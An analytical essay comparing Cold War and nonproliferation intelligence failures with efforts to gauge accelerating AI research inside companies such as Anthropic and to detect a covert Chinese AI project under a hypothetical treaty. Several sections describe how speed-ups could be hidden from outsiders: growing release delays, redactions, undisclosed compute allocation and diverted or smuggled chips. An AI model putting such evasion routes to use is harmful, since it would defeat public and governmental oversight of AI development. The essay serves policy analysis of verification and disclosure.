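Some critics of technological races conclude from these errors that the United States twice raced against an opponent that wasn't racing. It built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, but Germany had decided against a full program in 1942. It then hurried to build ICBMs because of a missile gap that did not exist. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had spent those years "countering an illusory threat". If the critics are right, both efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

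Some people who study AI risk apply the argument to their own field. They worry that well-meaning experts will support a national AI sprint in the belief that China is about to win, and will discover too late that China was not sprinting. They want good evidence that a rival is sprinting before anyone starts a sprint in response. They also warn that secrecy can let a false belief persist by preventing outsiders from checking it.

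False beliefs helped start both sprints, but they don't explain why the sprints continued. By the end of 1944 the Strasbourg papers had largely removed the fear of a German bomb, yet the Manhattan Project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned because there was no German bomb to deter. The United States also kept adding ICBMs after September 1961, even though its agencies knew by then that the Soviets had very few.

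The best reply to the critics is that a race can be worth running even if it later turns out to have been unnecessary. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a large effort, and proof might have come too late. Rivals also sometimes do race in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it built up Biopreparat after the United States had given up biological weapons.

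This reply is convincing for the decision to start the Manhattan Project. It is weaker for AI if sprinting could itself cause an accident. Suppose that losing the race and causing a disastrous accident would be equally bad, and that sprinting raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. Sprinting is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing by more than 10 points, which is impossible if the rival's chance of winning was already below 10%. A government would need a fairly good estimate of its rival's progress to tell whether that chance was below 10%, and it would have to be willing to slow down if the estimate fell.

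## How often secret nuclear programs were found in time

About 25 states have probably tried to develop nuclear weapons, enough for researchers to count successes and failures instead of relying on single cases. Outsiders usually suspected a program before it produced a bomb. But they often misjudged how far along it was, and discovering a program early did not always stop it.

### How often American estimates were right

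In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied whether American analysts had overestimated, underestimated or correctly estimated 16 of these programs. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that overestimates were much more common than either other result. Koch's *Weapons grade* gives Montgomery's count as nine overestimates in 16, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Reclassifying one of the nine would remove the majority.

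North Korea may need to be reclassified. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2010 Montgomery still found that assessment dubious. That November, North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Americans may have overestimated the program's pace in 2002, but the hall made it much more likely that they had been right that the program existed.

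The study tested policy, culture, organizations and institutions as explanations for the errors, and concluded that policy was the main cause. Montgomery observed that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as American policy toward it hardened. But alarming intelligence tends to produce tougher policies, so the warnings could also have influenced the policy, and sixteen cases are too few to separate the two effects.

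Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite result. He reports in Good Authority that British and American estimates in the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

The researchers may disagree partly because they counted different things. Suppose analysts made 20 judgments about each of 16 countries, and their only errors were overestimating nine of the countries once each. They would have been right in 311 of 320 judgments, or 97%, but a researcher who counted countries could record overestimates for nine of the 16. The difference in counting doesn't explain why the researchers disagree about which kind of error was more common.

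Accuracy also varied by period. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scored almost 200 judgments that American agencies made between 1957 and 1966 about whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them. According to its online appendix, the agencies were right 49% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 87% of the time from 1960 on. In the first two years they predicted with complete certainty 14 times that a country was seeking the bomb or would do so, and only six of those predictions were correct. Always answering "no" would have been right 58% of the time in those years, more often than the agencies, and 64% of the time from 1960 on, far less often than they were.

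Many of the early errors were false alarms about friendly countries such as West Germany, Italy and Canada. Miller argues that later estimates improved because the agencies learned from these failures. Better photographs are a less likely explanation, because the CORONA satellites were not used to watch the European allies for which the estimates improved. In later estimates of West Germany, analysts gave more weight to domestic opposition and Moscow's likely reaction. They had apparently stopped assuming that a country able to build a bomb would want one.

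These scores leave out 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words like "might" made them impossible to check. The scores also depend on what counts as pursuing a bomb. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* shows that major studies disagree about whether West Germany ever pursued one. The choice makes little difference to Miller's results, since using another researcher's classifications lowers the overall success rate only from 78% to 75%.

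### What inspectors caught and missed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well these inspections and other treaty monitoring have worked.

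The original inspections focused on sites that governments had declared and seem to have worked well there. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected site, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to.

Secret sites were much harder to detect. Inspectors failed to notice secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while under these inspections. They also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. In all six countries, outsiders exposed the program or the government abandoned it before it produced a bomb. But in North Korea, the first inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

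Inspectors depended heavily on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

The failure in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that makes it easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure under this agreement or under the strongest systems for monitoring American and Russian missiles and nuclear tests.

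This record is encouraging but based on few cases. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons with an Additional Protocol in force, and it expanded much of its program openly. A system that detects only half of all violations would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one case. The evidence on nuclear tests is better, because an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's. A network that detected only 60% of tests would have about a 5% chance of detecting all six. But North Korea announced its tests, and a state that wanted to hide one would probably make it smaller.

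The record also depends on how late a detection can come and still count as a success. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned. Baker tentatively calls the monitoring adequate, because the accusation probably came before the missile gave Russia a substantial advantage; the same delay would be a failure for a faster-moving technology.

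### Six programs compared

The dates below are approximate, especially the starting dates, because governments often began with research that could have served either purpose.

| Country | Start | First outside suspicion | Public exposure | What exposed it | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Late 1950s | 1958 | 1960 (reactor), 1986 (weapons) | Press leaks, then a whistleblower, Mordechai Vanunu | About 1967 |
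| South Africa | 1974 | 1977 | 1977 (test site), 1993 (bombs) | Soviet satellite photographs, then its own president | About 1979 |
| Libya | 1970 | 1970s | 2003 | Intelligence on its suppliers, then its own admission | None |
| Syria | About 2000 | Early to mid-2000s | 2007 | An Israeli air strike on its reactor | None |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | By the early 1990s | 2002 | An exiled opposition group | None known |
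| North Korea | About 1980 | Early 1980s | 1989 | Leaks of American satellite intelligence | Tested in 2006 |

Foreign governments suspected every one of these programs before it had produced a bomb. The warning time ranged from about two years for South Africa to more than 20 for North Korea, but both countries and Israel still built bombs. In 1977, foreign pressure stopped South Africa from using its test site but not from making weapons.

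An early suspicion can also be too weak to act on. An American U-2 photographed Israel's reactor site in 1958, but in January 1961 an official post-mortem concluded that the agencies had failed to detect the weapons program in time. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that an earlier warning would have mattered because early warning gives governments more ways to respond.

The table may sometimes credit the wrong source. The exiled Iranian group usually gets credit for revealing Iran's secret sites in 2002, but Baker is persuaded that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. Intelligence agencies' successes often stay classified, so agencies may also have suspected some programs earlier than the table shows. A British list of intelligence reports on foreign nuclear programs still has several titles blacked out, and the Wilson Center article suggests that most of them concern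 Israel.

Baker doubts that many successful programs remain undiscovered, since a government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has a reason to reveal it. That reason is not always strong enough, as Israel and South Africa both built bombs without announcing them. It also doesn't apply to governments that gave up before building a bomb, so the record of abandoned programs is probably less complete.

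Civilian nuclear power has mixed effects on detection. In another study, Miller found that a civilian program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected. Bollfrass found that agencies assessed countries with nuclear power less accurately, although stricter inspections improved their estimates. These findings are compatible because a civilian program attracts attention, but its dual-use equipment makes it harder to tell how much of the work is for weapons.

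### From giant plants to small centrifuge halls

The wartime plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. According to *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), which quotes the physicist R. Scott Kemp, the plant covered 44 acres, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

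A state that wants a few bombs doesn't need a plant as large as Oak Ridge, which could produce far more than one bomb's worth a year. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* estimates that about 1,000 centrifuges would occupy 500 square meters and draw 200 kilowatts. The Oak Ridge plant covered more than 350 times that area.

Satellites are much better at measuring a known centrifuge plant than at finding a hidden one. Photographs of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta show the production areas clearly enough to estimate its scale, but analysts already knew where to look. To find a secret plant, they would first need other information about its rough location.

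A search that finds nothing is also much weaker evidence of absence than it once was. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret enrichment plant. Finding nothing would lower that to about 2% if the plant would use diffusion and satellites had a 90% chance of spotting it, but only to about 19% if it would use centrifuges and satellites had a 5% chance.

Aerial or satellite photographs gave early warning of the reactors in Israel and North Korea, while informants and purchases were more important in exposing the centrifuge programs of Libya and Iran. Libya had bought its centrifuge equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. But Bollfrass found that estimates were typically less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports. British and American intelligence, for example, had watched Khan's early buying for Pakistan and still underestimated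 the country's progress.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) reviewed centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If this is right, watching imports will become less useful, because a state could make the parts at home.

Plutonium programs are still easier to detect, because reactors give off heat and leak small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton. Kemp told MIT News that a determined state could freeze these gases out of its exhaust. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reports that no country had deployed a reliable system for finding secret programs from such traces, partly because simple countermeasures work.

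### A simulation of AI helping both sides

AI could help a state design and hide a weapons program, but it could also help outsiders search satellite photographs and trade records. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a simple model of this contest. They give hiders and finders each a score and subtract one from the other:

hiders' advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect

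The hiders' score starts at 20 and the finders' score at 50. The hiders' score rises smoothly toward a ceiling of 120 because commercial AI keeps improving. The finders' score rises in occasional jumps because governments usually upgrade their monitoring after a crisis. When the scores are equal, a secret program has roughly an even chance of being detected. The chance of detection never falls below 10%, however much higher the hiders' score is.

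In the basic version, states start secret programs at a rate of one every 20 years. In another version, which Allison and Herzog call opportunistic, the rate rises to as much as four times that level once hiders are far ahead. The table gives the expected number of programs that escape detection over ten years:

| How fast AI improves hiders' tools | Ordinary upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, opportunistic states | Large, early upgrades, opportunistic states |
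|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (doubling in 3 years) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | About 0 |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario, in which AI stops improving at about the level of a capable graduate student. In the fastest scenario, it makes almost no difference unless states are opportunistic. Allison and Herzog conclude that, if AI improves that quickly, governments should rely more on restricting dangerous tools and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. AI has already passed the graduate-student level, so the two faster scenarios are more relevant.

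The basic results are easy to reproduce by hand. In the model, detection goes from almost certain to very unlikely soon after hiders take the lead. Each year that hiders are ahead therefore adds about 0.045 to the expected number of undetected programs (the yearly rate of 0.05 times a 90% chance of escape). Hiders lead for the last 3.7 years in the slowest scenario, which gives 0.17, and for 8.9 years in the fastest, which gives 0.40.

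The results therefore depend heavily on the starting scores, which Allison and Herzog chose because they seemed plausible. If the finders started at 60 instead of 50, the slowest scenario would give about 0.08 undetected programs instead of 0.17. Allison and Herzog rightly present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI improves fastest, but their published formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

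The greatest uncertainty is whether better AI would make a nuclear program easier to hide. Montgomery argues that states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programs, as they often did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is widely available and can replace some of the expertise these states lacked. That seems plausible for design work, but a state would still have to obtain uranium and build a plant.

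The rate of new secret programs is also uncertain because some may not have been discovered. Allison and Herzog support their assumed rate by counting only programs that began after 1991 and that outsiders later uncovered. This count gives a similar rate, about one every 17 years, but the true rate could be higher.

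## Which methods would reveal faster AI research inside companies

The leading AI companies operate openly and say they are automating their own research. According to the think tank IFP, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully automate it by 2028. Outsiders therefore need to judge how fast the work is going, since they already know that it exists and what it is for.

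Outsiders can check their methods against an estimate for one company. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied internal records at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It is less reliable than an opened archive, but it is the closest thing to ground truth on how much hidden AI research has sped up. A good outside method should have detected a change of this size.

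### Publications and staff

Flerov inferred an American bomb program from missing publications, but this method would reveal almost nothing about the pace of AI research. In 2020 OpenAI published details of how it had built GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed measurements of how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. IFP describes what companies publish now as minimal, but companies have good commercial reasons to keep such details from competitors whether or not their research is speeding up. If the chance of silence is 95% with a speed-up and 90% without one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06.

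Employees know much more, and many of them speak publicly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI development, partly on the premise that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. That many insiders probably wouldn't have signed if nothing unusual were happening, but the letter gave no specific evidence, and nobody could have used it to estimate how fast research was moving.

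Employees are also poor judges of how fast research is progressing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

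An employee who reveals internal figures takes a legal risk. California's SB 53 protects AI workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Fast research is not illegal, so an employee who revealed only its pace might struggle to claim that protection.

The number of possible whistleblowers may also fall. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the technical staff of the leading companies in the thousands. Under the simple leak model, replacing 90% of a company's informed staff with AI systems would reduce the expected number of leaks by 90%. The AI systems would leave records of their work, but the company would control those records too.

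### Data centers and small experiments

Satellite photographs can show how big a company's data centers are, but not how it divides their computing power between research and customers. If a company raised the share it uses for research from 20% to 40% without adding chips, its research computing would double, but its data centers would look the same from above.

Companies rarely have to disclose how they divide their computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion on it.

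Monitoring data centers would have been a poor way to detect Anthropic's speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, had not caused the speed-up, so even an exact count of the chips Anthropic used for training would not have revealed it.

Inventing a better training method can also take very little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in the main stage of training their Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. For each innovation, it adds up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and estimates the capacity of the hardware.

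About half of the innovations needed no more than 8 H100 equivalents. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. A quarter of the innovations required negligible computation, though some of these needed many chips at once. Scher, who cites Barnett's result, considers a cluster of 8 H100s small enough to be effectively undetectable.

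But Scher reports that many ideas that look promising in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on scale. Proving that an idea works can therefore take far more computing than inventing it. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and many of these later tests, so they understate how much computing the research used. The hardware used to develop new innovations was also growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. On that trend, the typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028.

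This would make a covert state project easier to detect, but it would help much less with a company that already runs large data centers for its customers. The company can test its ideas in the same data centers, and 1,000 chips would be 0.1% of the million in the example above.

### Released models and revenue

Released models are the best public evidence, because anyone can test them. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests into a single score. It found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Outsiders can therefore detect an acceleration from public data, but Epoch's analysis included a model from November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the change. Epoch also has to allow for release schedules, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

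The same approach had not detected the later acceleration by August 2026. According to IFP, Epoch's tests showed no recent speed-up, whereas METR's analysis dates Anthropic's to about October 2025. The results differ partly because METR could include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. The scores of its internal models no longer fitted that explanation.

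A growing delay before release can hide a speed-up completely. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1 point a month, and the company releases each model two months after finishing it. Then its research doubles in speed. If the delay stayed at two months, released models would gain 10 points over the next six months instead of 6, and outsiders might notice. But if the delay grew to four months over that period, released models would still gain 6 points, while the gap between the internal model and the public one would grow from 2 points to 8.

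Revenue is another public sign, but it is even harder to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so total revenue would grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate rose.

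This effect can be strong. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside companies. Anthropic has published some of this evidence. For example, The Decoder reports that Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code.

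Code is fairly easy to count, but it is only part of research. Another Anthropic figure shows that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that if each line was as useful as before, AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

The assumption about usefulness matters a lot. Suppose that code and other work are equally important to research:

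research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has doubled.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the percentages depend on how broad a definition of "led" those ratings used. The increase is more convincing than the percentages themselves, because a consistent bias in the ratings could not easily produce such a large change in six months.

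Even an accurate share would not give the rate of progress. If Claude led 26% of the work and people did the other 74% at their old pace, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times its previous level. A larger speed-up would also require AI to help people with the work they still led.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work for models to improve twice as fast. Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model made employees about 4 times as productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that staff working about 5 times as fast would be enough. By Redwood's estimate, a fourfold productivity gain would have meant that progress had already nearly doubled. Until researchers settle this, outsiders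 can't reliably estimate progress from a productivity figure.

### Reasons to impress and to reassure

A company may want its research to look fast if it is selling shares, or manageable if it is worried about regulation. Anthropic has had both motives in 2026. In its public August risk report, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

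The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace. A company with such a threshold has a reason to prefer a figure just below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

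In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

These claims are still better evidence than Khrushchev's boasts about missile production, because Anthropic gave specific figures and let an outside group compare some of them with internal records. The August report was roughly right about the size of the speed-up, though it made the doubling sound further off than the private estimates did.

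### How METR reached its estimate

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. The table compares it with other evidence about the pace, some of which measures quite different things:

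| Evidence | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's tests, August 2026 | Progress of released models | No recent change |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | The company's research | Less than 2 times |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | Amount of code | 8 times |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | Employees' speed at their own work | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | Benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
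| The same analysis with all developers' models | Benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

The figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

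METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can't keep doubling its staff for long, while AI that speeds up research could help build better models, which could then speed it up further.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact figure, but METR could at least report that the redactions had happened and how much they mattered.

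### Outsiders have recently guessed too low

People forecasting AI have recently underestimated its progress, whereas the analysts behind the missile gap overestimated their rival. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration METR reported "very unexpected", although they belong to a group known for predicting rapid progress. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

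Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. He was not surprised himself, and argues that the result fits both what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying and the progress outsiders could already see. About six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

These are only a few forecasts, and METR would not have been surprised by the top of Greenblatt's range. Still, they suggest that outsiders should take companies' statements about their own pace more seriously than they have. But outsiders shouldn't raise every estimate to make up for past mistakes, because that is partly how intelligence agencies came to overestimate Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

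### Disclosure instead of inference

Outsiders would have much less to infer if companies had to publish a few internal figures. American law requires very little such disclosure. California and New York make leading developers publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither state requires figures on automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also require confidential reports to the government on catastrophic risks from internal use. Another bill would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research.

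The argument for requiring disclosure is that the public bears some of the risk but can't see it. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) describes companies' private AI development as a serious threat to society. At a September briefing, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use the models internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

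*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) considers a much more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, which would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher could see. Cotra helped run an earlier METR study that relied on questionnaires. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask companies to describe their training in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a danger it had not already thought of. The companies could also redact their answers. With full transparency, rival researchers could spot problems as they arose.

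Cotra accepts that this would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. This is a strong objection to publishing training methods, because publishing them could speed up the research that worries people. It is a much weaker objection to publishing a rate of progress, which shows that a company has found something but doesn't reveal what it found.

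IFP thinks the commercial and security concerns are mostly manageable, and wants companies to publish measures of research automation, including how they divide their computing power. But it opposes requiring this by law, and would limit mandates to matters such as risk management and incidents. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a company can withdraw whatever becomes awkward, just as Anthropic was free to drop METR's check on computing.

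The work involved is a poor reason for a company to refuse an assessment. METR's team spent about 28 person-weeks on its assessment, and Anthropic's staff spent time on it too, but the total is still small for a company with thousands of employees or billions in revenue.

The date on which a model became available to most of a company's employees is among the most useful facts the company could publish, and among the safest. METR used these dates for Anthropic's models to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. If every company published them along with the models' benchmark scores, outsiders could correct for release delays without learning how the companies trained the models. A company might reasonably ask to wait a few months before publishing, but the faster its research goes, the more progress outsiders would miss during that wait. If research moves at twice its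 earlier pace, a figure that is six months out of date misses progress that would previously have taken a year.

Independent evaluators inside the companies could check the figures as they appeared. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Scher cites a stronger precedent. Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They don't need the owner's invitation, so they can criticize a plant without losing access.

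## The chance of finding a covert state AI project

If a state hid an entire AI project, outsiders would first have to discover that it existed, whereas regulators can send inspectors to a company they already know about. Researchers usually study this problem using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to limit AI, which a hidden project would violate. The two countries' chance of catching a violation would depend mostly on how much computing the project used and how many years it needed.

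### How much computing China could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It recommends a policy called Plan A but does not predict that governments will adopt it. *AI 2040* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. It assigns this range an 80% probability.

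The scenario's world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project. The scenario's hidden project is smaller, at about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total.

Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, outlines the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It starts with all the AI chips in the world and subtracts those that inspectors could locate. Most chips are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of the few companies that design and make them. By the scenario's estimate, this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that China might have hidden. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview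 with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, similarly report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare.

This is a capacity projection, like the 1957 American estimate that Soviet factories could supply 500 missiles. It describes what China could hide if it tried, not whether it would try. American officials could also suspect a hidden AI project "without unambiguous evidence" of it. They suspected a weapons accident at Sverdlovsk within a year but waited more than a decade for proof.

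Members of the team report different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their range is correspondingly wide, with its top 14 times its bottom. It also assumes that the United States carries out the policy well, so a careless American government should expect to miss more projects.

### Why the time needed matters

In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100 equivalents go to AI research. A hidden project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of that computing power. By the scenario's estimate, it would therefore need more than a decade to build AI that could give China a decisive advantage. Published research would help the hidden project, so Plan A slows the search for better algorithms and gets most of its progress from additional chips, which the hidden project can't easily obtain.

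Outsiders are much more likely to detect a slow project. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they have a 65% chance over ten years but only 27% over three. The paper concludes that outsiders would very probably detect a project of this size by 2040, even without better technology, though with less confidence than in its other conclusions about the project. Its scenario also assumes much better lie detectors by then. That assumption is speculative, since scientists have not established that today's polygraphs work as screening tools.

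The estimate of a decade depends heavily on when the agreement starts. The scenario starts it about a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research. If AI could already do most of the research, a hidden project would begin much closer to its goal, which the authors consider far more worrying. Three of them now expect AI to reach that point in 2027, so an agreement in 2029 could come too late for the ten-year estimate to apply.

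The agreement might also end before the hidden project succeeds. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that AI 2040's own authors see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. They individually give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. If the agreement collapsed, inspections would probably stop, but China could then race openly with far more computing than it had hidden.

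### What chip smuggling already shows

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organization C4ADS, presents evidence of this from Chinese government records and Asian trade data. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty shipments, worth about $13.4 million, also reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025.

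At about $30,000 per chip, the price in the university cases, the two sets of cases together come to only about 500 chips. The cases are good evidence that undeclared channels exist, but weak evidence of how many chips pass through them. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the volume.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures allow for undetected smuggling. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents.

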